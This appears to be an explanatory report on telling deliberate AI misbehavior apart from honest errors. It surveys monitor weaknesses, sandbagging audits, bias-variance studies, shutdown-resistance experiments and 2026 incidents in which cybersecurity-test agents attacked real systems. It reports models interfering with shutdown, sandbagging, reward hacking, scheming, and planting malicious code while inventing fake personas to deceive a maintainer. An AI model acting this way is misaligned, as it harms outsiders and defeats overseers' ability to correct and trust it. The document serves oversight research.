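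When monitors had to quote evidence of safety violations, they missed fewer bad responses but flagged many more good ones, perhaps because having to find a quotation led them to read too much into harmless text. This could be a particular problem with honest errors, which leave plenty of odd-looking text to quote.

Training a monitor on known misbehavior had mixed results. Training a small model on insecure code cut its miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for code that exploited loopholes from 49% to 86%. A version trained on responses to misleading hints missed few bad responses of any kind, but only because it flagged most responses, including 64% to 93% of the good ones.

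Training on innocent cases can help an auditor avoid false positives. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) studied a related task, in which an auditor questions a model to find out whether it has a hidden behavior. With their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings. They then rewarded it for doing better than a second investigation of the same model, and used models with no hidden behavior for half of its training cases. The auditor, a small model, matched a much larger one overall, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99%. Rosu and Wang found that the innocent cases were necessary for this.

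Long transcripts make monitors more suspicious of innocent agents. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (*Paranoid Monitors*, 2026) used a simulated task in which an agent reads a woman's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They made matched pairs of runs, one with an unauthorised payment and one without, and lengthened many of them with harmless email and file searches. Monitors rated how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5. On shorter transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave clearly higher ratings to the runs with unauthorised payments for some types of violation. On transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the average difference was close to zero. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the runs without unauthorised payments as more suspicious than the runs with them.

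A threshold chosen on short runs could therefore flag far too many long ones. It may wrongly flag honest failures most often where struggling agents keep working for longer, as they did on the airline tasks in SILENT-Bench.

Splitting the work between two models partly solved the problem. The first read the whole transcript and listed the relevant facts in neutral terms, and the second judged only the list. For most types of violation, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points even on the longest transcripts. However, the first model's instructions were specific to the type of violation in the test, and an operator watching live runs would not know in advance which type to look for. The neutral wording also sometimes removed the signs that something was wrong.

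### Whether a transcript can show intent

All of these tests attach a label to a transcript. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have argued that intent doesn't fit this scheme because it depends on how a transcript relates to the agent that produced it. Two agents can give the same wrong answer in a test, one because it doesn't know the right answer and the other because it is hiding what it knows. A label that described only the transcript would have to be the same for both, even though only the second agent's error is deliberate.

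One example of the difficulty is an agent that writes code for an AI company. The agent uses a library function that passes text to a database. Unless someone cleans the text first, an outsider could insert commands that the database would run. The function's description doesn't make clear whether it cleans the text, and it does not. The agent notes in its reasoning that the function leaves the text uncleaned and that this is an opportunity to escape. It then calls the function without cleaning the text, and the vulnerable code goes into service.

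The case is clear only because of that remark in the transcript. The tool calls alone would also fit an agent that assumed the function would clean the text, which would be a capability failure. *AutoMonitor-Bench* would count the insecure code as misbehavior either way, so a perfect score on that part of the benchmark would not show that a monitor can tell deliberate misbehavior from a capability failure.

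In MALT's staged runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sabotaged its tasks because METR had told it to. It was following instructions, so this was not deliberate misbehavior, but the edited transcripts read like a saboteur's. A monitor that flags one of these runs gets the label right, but anyone who concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had wanted to sabotage the task would be wrong.

Still, the argument doesn't show that transcripts are useless as evidence of intent. A leak is a fact about the tank, but readings from a second inflow meter can reveal it. The strength of a transcript as evidence depends on how much more often a deliberate agent would produce it than a mistaken one.

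A remark about escaping can nearly settle whether a violation was deliberate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mistakes outnumber deliberate violations by 100 to 1 among agents that make this insecure call, and that 30% of the deliberate agents write such a remark but only one mistaken agent in 100,000 does. If the remark appears, the odds shift from 100 to 1 against a deliberate violation to 300 to 1 in favour. If it does not appear, the odds against rise only to about 143 to 1.

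The researchers accept that many transcripts are clear enough to be useful, and METR's natural reward hacks support this. The o3 agent described the effect of its change to the scoring function, so the change can hardly have been a mistake. The agent that slowed down the grader's clock explained the trick in a code comment. Operators can learn from such cases what their agents are doing wrong now, and the number of confirmed cases is a minimum for how often agents deliberately misbehave.

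That minimum could fall without any improvement in the agents' behavior, because training that penalises revealing remarks can lead agents to leave them out. Monitors can also accept an agent's own account too readily. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which a group of AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts and found that it often adopted the agent's perspective uncritically. A monitor that did the same might have accepted the clinical-trial agent's claim that its falsified laboratory values were data corrections.

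When a transcript contains no revealing remarks, monitors need evidence from outside it. The UK researchers treat talk of intent as shorthand for predictions about what an agent will do. For instance, if the coding agent made an honest mistake, it should start cleaning the text once somebody tells it that the function does not clean it. Testing such a prediction requires further runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, likewise point out that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures that are visible only across several. METR suggests looking for sandbagging by comparing a model's performance on different tasks.

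Access to the agent itself may not be enough either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could question the models, examine their internal activations and train them further, but it could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the benign models. Tests that relied on the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Simple classifiers applied to the internal activations showed more promise.

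## Running the same task many times to separate chance from a consistent aim

The simplest way to get evidence from outside a transcript is to run the same task again. If the refund agent refunds the unreturned item on every attempt, chance is a poor explanation. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Anthropic fellowship program, used repeated runs to study the broader question of whether capable AI systems, when they fail, will consistently pursue a wrong goal or be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

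### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the right result and the model's average result over many runs. *Variance* measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every run goes wrong in the same way, and it approaches 1 as the errors become inconsistent.

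For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which of a project's automated tests each run's code passed. Suppose a task has four tests, and two agents each fail exactly one test in every run. Both have an error of 0.25. The first agent always fails the third test. Its results never vary, so all of its error is bias. The second agent fails each of the four tests equally often, so it passes each test in 75% of runs. Its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

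| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the third test | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails a random test | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

### What the repeated runs showed

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software in 500 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and answered safety questions, for example about being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 runs per task, which for SWE-bench meant 15,000 runs per model. On the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

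On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they became good at aiming for the right point before they could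 reach it reliably.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AIs that consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal, and they think the results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

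### Disputes about the result

The word "incoherence" drew the most criticism. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, and asked why that should reassure anyone. A co-author of the paper replied that such a model would be safer than a consistent one, because any unintended goal would differ between runs and over time. The team conceded that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised the paper and the blog post to make clear that they had measured only how consistent errors are across runs.

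The finding about longer reasoning could also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one. The extra variance would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

Errors on benchmarks may also be a poor guide to errors on long agent tasks. Most of the tests were single questions, and the SWE-bench runs stopped after 250 messages or an hour. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. By these counts, about 85% of the failed runs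 came from pairs that never succeeded. If each run is scored as a pass or a fail, variance makes up only about 10% of the error.

This fits poorly with the idea that variance dominates on long tasks, although a pass-or-fail score treats three different failures as the same. The mixed pairings seem to fit that idea better. Lee found no significant difference between the tools that successful and failed runs used in the first half of a run. A difference appeared later, and each call to an unusual tool raised the chance of another unusual call immediately afterward by 23 percentage points.

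How much agents' scores fall on longer tasks depends on the type of task. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten models three times on each of 396 tasks. The average score, with credit for partial success, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but hardly changed for document processing (0.74 to 0.71).

### Honest errors that repeat

*The Hot Mess of AI* equates failures dominated by bias with "systematic misalignment". RobertM objected that a model can also be biased because it lacks ability. Many honest errors do repeat. An agent that confuses pounds with kilograms will make the same error in every run, and so will an agent whose instructions give the wrong unit.

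In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 software repairs. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five repairs failed. For Llama 4, this happened on 33 tasks. The failed repairs for one task resembled each other far more than repairs for different tasks did, which Mehta takes as a sign that the agent repeated the same misreading. The comparison favors this interpretation because any two repairs of the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code, whether or not they share a misreading.

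Clearer evidence comes from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), in which models followed paths in images and answered with a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are far too many possible sequences for this to be chance, and a model has no obvious reason to get the colors wrong on purpose.

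In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and used disagreement between the runs to detect failures, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. This method would miss repeated honest errors, because an agent that misreads a task the same way every time produces no disagreement.

### Deliberate misbehavior in only some runs

An agent may also break a rule deliberately in a few runs and behave well in the rest. Suppose an outcome can only be right or wrong, and it is wrong in a share *q* of runs. The error is then *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so

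incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) / *q* = 1 − *q*

For a single outcome of this kind, incoherence is the share of runs that go right. An agent that knowingly pays an improper refund in 3% of runs has an incoherence of 0.97, the same as an agent that misreads the order in 3% of runs.

Low rates like this are realistic. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave agents opportunities to scheme, for example to preserve themselves or acquire resources. Without prompts that encouraged scheming, the rate was near zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Even tests designed to tempt models into breaking rules can produce fairly low rates. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) cites a set of 26 such tests in which o4-mini covertly broke rules 8.7% of the time and o3 13.0%.

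RobertM complained that *The Hot Mess of AI* assumes that models don't scheme deceptively. One of the authors replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. That holds for an agent that pursues its aim in every run. But RobertM pointed out to a commenter that a schemer could look incoherent and friendly while researchers are measuring it. Another commenter noted that acting at random is often the best strategy in a game, and that the paper's measure would count such play as incoherent. For example, a thief is harder to catch if he steals at random times.

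### Rerunning a flagged task

Repeating a task is mainly useful to a monitor for testing whether a bad result was a fluke. Suppose the archive agent leaves a condition out of its query by chance in 1% of runs. If investigators rerun the task ten times and live records disappear in three or more reruns, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because slips at that rate would produce such a result only about once in 9,000 sets of ten. But a misread date format, a fast clock and a deliberate deletion could each make the records disappear every time. Ten deletions in ten reruns would therefore rule out a fluke without changing the relative odds of these three causes.

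If the deletion does not happen again, chance becomes a more likely explanation, but a deliberate violation that occurs in only some runs remains possible. The table shows the highest deletion rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a given number of reruns without a deletion.

| Clean reruns | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Ruling out a rare behavior therefore takes many runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored runs, reviewers had to sort 90 deliberate violations from 133 honest errors. Rerunning all 223 cases ten times each would take 2,230 runs, and a hundred times each would take 22,300, more than twice the original 10,000.

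The reruns also have to be done under the same conditions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used 100 to 300 runs per setting to measure how often models took harmful actions in simulations. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers measured both in the same session. An investigator who compares today's reruns with last month's logs could mistake a difference between sessions for a change in the agent.

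Investigators must also decide what counts as the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that reach the same outcome each time from agents that take the same path to it. Results published by Princeton show that agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions across runs but vary the order. In the archive case, comparing which records disappeared makes more sense than comparing the exact commands.

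Repetition also requires an environment that investigators can restart. Mehta gave each software repair a fresh copy of the code, and Khanal and colleagues copied the files for every run, although their web research tasks still used the live internet. Hägele and colleagues note that real-world actions usually can't be reset. Rerunning the refund agent on the live system could pay the customer again, so the company would need a copy of the order database and a simulated payment service. Any copy would also have to preserve the original's faults. If engineers rebuilt the archive database with a correct clock, the deletions would stop, and a steady sensor fault would look like chance.

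Sometimes it helps to change the environment on purpose. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent kept failing a simulated task because it used improvised stands. It had made the same mistake in 14 of 16 trials in an earlier simulator with different code, which suggests that the agent, not the simulator, was at fault.

Testing an agent on a different task may reveal more than repeating the same one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently within one task but not across tasks. If an archive agent is misreading dates by mistake, it should also misread them in tasks where the error gains it nothing. If it is breaking rules to meet targets, it should be more likely to break them when it has a target, whether or not the task involves dates.

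Investigators can also rerun the same task while changing the information available to the agent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating a failed run with the relevant safety information inserted again just before the decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of that information during a long task. A second rerun would give the agent a way to ask for more information before it takes a risky action. If the agent still fails in both reruns, the post attributes the failure to its values, but an agent that lacked the skill for the task could also fail both times.

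## The shutdown experiments and the effect of a clearer instruction

Investigators can also reword an instruction while keeping the task and the facts the same. If an agent broke a rule because it couldn't tell which of two instructions took priority, telling it which one does should stop the violations. In 2025 researchers used this test in a dispute about AI models that had interfered with their own shutdown.

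In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in 9 of 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

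Nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown in these runs, so their interference was not deliberate misbehavior under the definition by information. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs.

Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Palisade responded with four clearer wordings. The mildest added "even if you have not completed the task", and the strictest said that allowing the shutdown came before any other instruction. Interference became less common but did not stop. With the mildest wording, OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of runs. However, Palisade had also made small changes to the setup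 that increased interference. The largest increase came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, so this move should have reduced interference.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action after the warning was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. If the model first tried to hand in its answers, they counted the run as non-compliant. Palisade would not have counted that as interference, so the two teams' rates are not comparable. The table shows the Gemini results, with 1,000 runs per row.

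| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| The same, with priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior in this environment better than a drive to survive did. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they expected that resistance could reappear in a modified environment.

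Simply telling Gemini to comply raised its compliance rate from 7% to 84%. The clarified version added the last 16 points, but it both stated the priority and told the model to keep requesting problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes took no action, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Those runs were honest attempts to comply that the strict count recorded as failures, so the priority statement may account for less than the full 16 points.

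### The rates that remained

Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. With such an instruction in the user's message, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of runs when the instruction said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the shutdown was given priority over every other instruction.

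Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives very different figures for Grok 4, whose rate rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The position of the instruction may explain the gap, since Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message and Palisade had found that models obeyed less when the instruction was in the system prompt. If so, the instruction's position affected Grok 4 more than its clarity did.

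The exact wording also mattered. In their own environment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than their own. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project from BlueDot, tested both on o4-mini using Palisade's code and way of counting. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording in the system prompt, and in none of 100 runs with wording modelled on DeepMind's. DeepMind's finding of no interference by o4-mini therefore doesn't depend on its own environment or way of counting. But the project changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the problems together, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

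Palisade thinks training most likely teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. Live Science quotes Palisade as saying that unclear instructions and survival behavior "can't be the whole explanation". In the comments on Palisade's first post, a co-author wrote that the team mostly did not think a survival drive was a good explanation. The two teams therefore disagreed less than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggested.

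### Newer models

In 2026, Palisade Research repeated the experiment with a robot dog, as described in its *Technical Report*. A language model controlled the robot on patrol and sometimes saw a person press the robot's shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the two rates differ. Explicitly instructing the model to allow the shutdown reduced the behavior in simulation but did not eliminate it.

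Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. They inserted a request to stop into recorded software work and measured whether the model stopped. The model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

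These low rates don't show that newer models would leave a shutdown mechanism alone, because the test gave them no mechanism to interfere with. A model failed by continuing to work, refusing to stop, or postponing the stop. The study also did not include o3 or Grok 4, so it cannot show whether their behavior has changed.

Earlier runs without the signature check suggest that doubt about who sent the request is another source of honest confusion. On command-line tasks, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of runs without the check and 0% with it, while Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it. Such doubt can be reasonable because an attacker could plant a false request in a file. When Biyani and colleagues planted such requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. The signature check alone may not account for the improvement, because the version with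 the check also gave the models an explicit command for stopping and a reminder with each request.

Even when a request had been verified, a failure to stop could have several causes. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the sender. But in 18.5% of the failures in those conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a slip than resistance. Another test combined an order to stop at once with a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. Kimi K3 responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

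### What clarifying an instruction can separate

The test works best if the investigator removes the ambiguity, holds everything else fixed and reruns the task. For the shutdown experiments, three explanations lead to different predictions about whether interference continues. The table also includes two of DeepMind's other changes.

| Explanation | Shutdown has stated priority | Shutdown comes after the task | Priority stated, and the model faces replacement |
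|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion about priorities | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Trained tendency to finish tasks | May continue | Stops | May continue, but no more often |
| Drive to survive | May continue | May continue | May continue, probably more often |

Gemini's results fit the first row. They also fit a weak tendency to finish tasks, or a weak drive to survive, that a firm instruction overrides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that confusion and a trained tendency to finish tasks are equally likely before the test, and that a clear instruction has a 95% chance of stopping a confused model and a 30% chance of stopping a model with the tendency. If interference drops to zero, the odds become about 3 to 1 in favour of confusion. If it continues, they become 14 to 1 in favour of the tendency. Continued interference is therefore stronger evidence, but only if the new wording really is clear,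 and an investigator who has tried just one wording may overrate it.

If a model still interferes with shutdown after a clearer instruction, that does not by itself show a drive to survive, because a tendency to finish tasks could also explain it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the shutdown results may not yet distinguish self-preservation from unclear instructions or incentives to complete a task, and they call for control experiments that would. DeepMind's version of the experiment, in which the shutdown comes after the task, is one such control.

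A tendency to finish tasks doesn't predict one of Palisade's results. Interference with shutdown rose substantially in every model it tested when the prompt warned that the model would "never run again". Palisade thought the models had probably recognised this scenario as fiction. A commenter on its post tried a prompt that awarded points for finishing the problems, or for allowing the shutdown once the model had been notified of it. Adding a similar warning to that prompt did not appreciably increase interference. This counts against a strong survival drive in the models tested.

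An agent that understands an instruction to allow a shutdown, and breaks it to finish some maths problems, has misbehaved deliberately even if it has no drive to survive. Some of the models Palisade tested later copied out the instruction correctly and reported that they had done the opposite, but an admission made after a run doesn't show what the model understood during it.

A commenter on DeepMind's post made a related objection. A model may work out that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still obey a firm instruction, so obedience doesn't show that the model didn't reason this way. A DeepMind author replied that it matters whether a goal comes from the prompt or persists across tasks, because developers can limit a goal from the prompt with a further instruction. The commenter thought the danger would be much the same if a model reached the same conclusion again in every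 task.

### Other reasons why a clearer prompt can work

A clearer prompt may change behavior by revealing what a test is about. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among non-compliant runs, this happened in 33% of those without a shutdown instruction and 89% of those with a plain one. Non-compliance was much rarer with the instruction, so the number of non-compliant runs that raised this possibility still fell, from roughly 310 to 140 per thousand runs. One of them compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might assume that the real challenge was to get the key anyway. A prompt that puts the shutdown above everything else reveals which answer the examiner wants, so a model that obeys in the test may not obey when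 it believes the situation is real.

Shutdown requests can make a situation look like a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the developer conversations, the average rating rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included the shutdown exchange. A separate set of transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the ratings exaggerate the problem. They also don't measure whether the tested models believed they were being tested.

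A more emphatic instruction can also deter an agent that understood the original one. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and recorded how 23 models behaved. Telling a model not to act in ways that people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects. An agent that knowingly breaks a mildly worded rule might therefore obey a forceful one, and its violations would fall to zero, as a confused agent's would.

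Another problem arises when researchers have adjusted a scenario until the unwanted behavior appears. The high rate may then depend partly on accidental details of that version, so almost any later change is likely to lower it. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of removing a threat from such a scenario and wrongly taking the drop as proof of self-preservation. A drop after clarifying an instruction could be misread in the same way. Järviniemi's team reduced the risk by adjusting their scenarios on randomly chosen combinations of features and models, then measuring each feature's effect while the others varied independently.

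Rewording a request can have a large effect even when its meaning stays the same. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the rate at which a model misstated a function's range changed by at least 50 percentage points when the function's two parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigator can check for such effects by trying several versions of the clarification, and by testing an equally long and emphatic instruction about something irrelevant. If the irrelevant instruction also stops the violations, the clarification probably didn't work by making the priorities clearer.

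In the archive example, the investigator could add that the rule about live records applies even if the database then misses its size target. An agent that had thought the target came first should stop. But an agent that misread the dates or relied on the fast clock would delete the same 400 records again, because it wouldn't know that the rule applied.

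## Attacks on real targets during cybersecurity tests

An agent that breaks a rule only because it is mistaken about the facts should stop once someone corrects it. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on agents that had attacked real people and companies during cybersecurity exercises. In their reasoning, the agents often described the victims as part of a simulation. If they believed this, the attacks were closer to honest errors than to deliberate misbehavior.

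In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Hacking is the assignment, so the agent does wrong only when it attacks something outside the exercise. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks so they can measure its full hacking ability.

### Two sets of incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its own tests, which it had found by searching old transcripts. In all four, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, so Claude started with false information. The instructions also didn't say which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

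Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in its run and planted malicious code in PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually entered an outsider's machine.

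Only Mythos 5 and the research model described the internet itself as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a legitimate target. The early Opus 4.6 treated the outsider's machine as part of the exercise.

AISI's incident happened in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

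In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the agent called them an "honest mistake". It then appeared to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again.

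AISI did not give Mythos 5 a false briefing like the one in Anthropic's tests. The model itself came up with the idea that the maintainer was simulated, and in its reasoning it called the people it was deceiving "personas". In some runs, AISI's instructions had a different flaw, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

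In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes accidental from deliberate internet access but says that both sets of incidents involved a lack of monitoring.

### The same evidence in and out of context

In July 2026, Anthropic described three of its incidents and called them closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

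One reason was an experiment in which Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI run on its own to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the run, the agent's reasoning had clearly identified only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and taken no position on the rest. So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, which counts against a simple capability failure.

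The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agent had been told that it had no internet access, while the copies saw each result without that context. An agent that believed what it had been told could reasonably expect an elaborate simulation to produce realistic results.

But the briefing can't easily explain how the agent's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to the PyPI plan, around the 70th action, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the agent published the malicious code, around the 1,400th. Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so an agent that weighed it fairly should have become more worried.

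Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question included a promise that the operators would not see the reply (27% of answers, compared with 13% ordinarily). When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked to justify going ahead.

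### Which information stopped the agents

Anthropic also replayed the runs from chosen points with some information changed. When it added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which the agent said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The agent backed down only when it was told outright, in a tool result, that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. In those replays it never uploaded the code by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

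The other two agents that Anthropic studied closely responded to different changes.

| Agent | Change with little effect | Change that stopped most or all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system in the tool results | A direct statement that the machine was real |
| Research model | A real company's name in view (5.5% of replays stopped) | A sentence placed in its own reasoning, saying that the target was real (100% stopped) |
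| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old (67% still engaged the target, against 69% before) | A notice that access was not permitted (23%), or a firmer one from the operator (0%) |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its mistake was about permission, which it questioned in only 1.5% of replays. When investigators asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company, it conceded every time that it had no permission. This looks like a mistaken assumption that the agent did not check.

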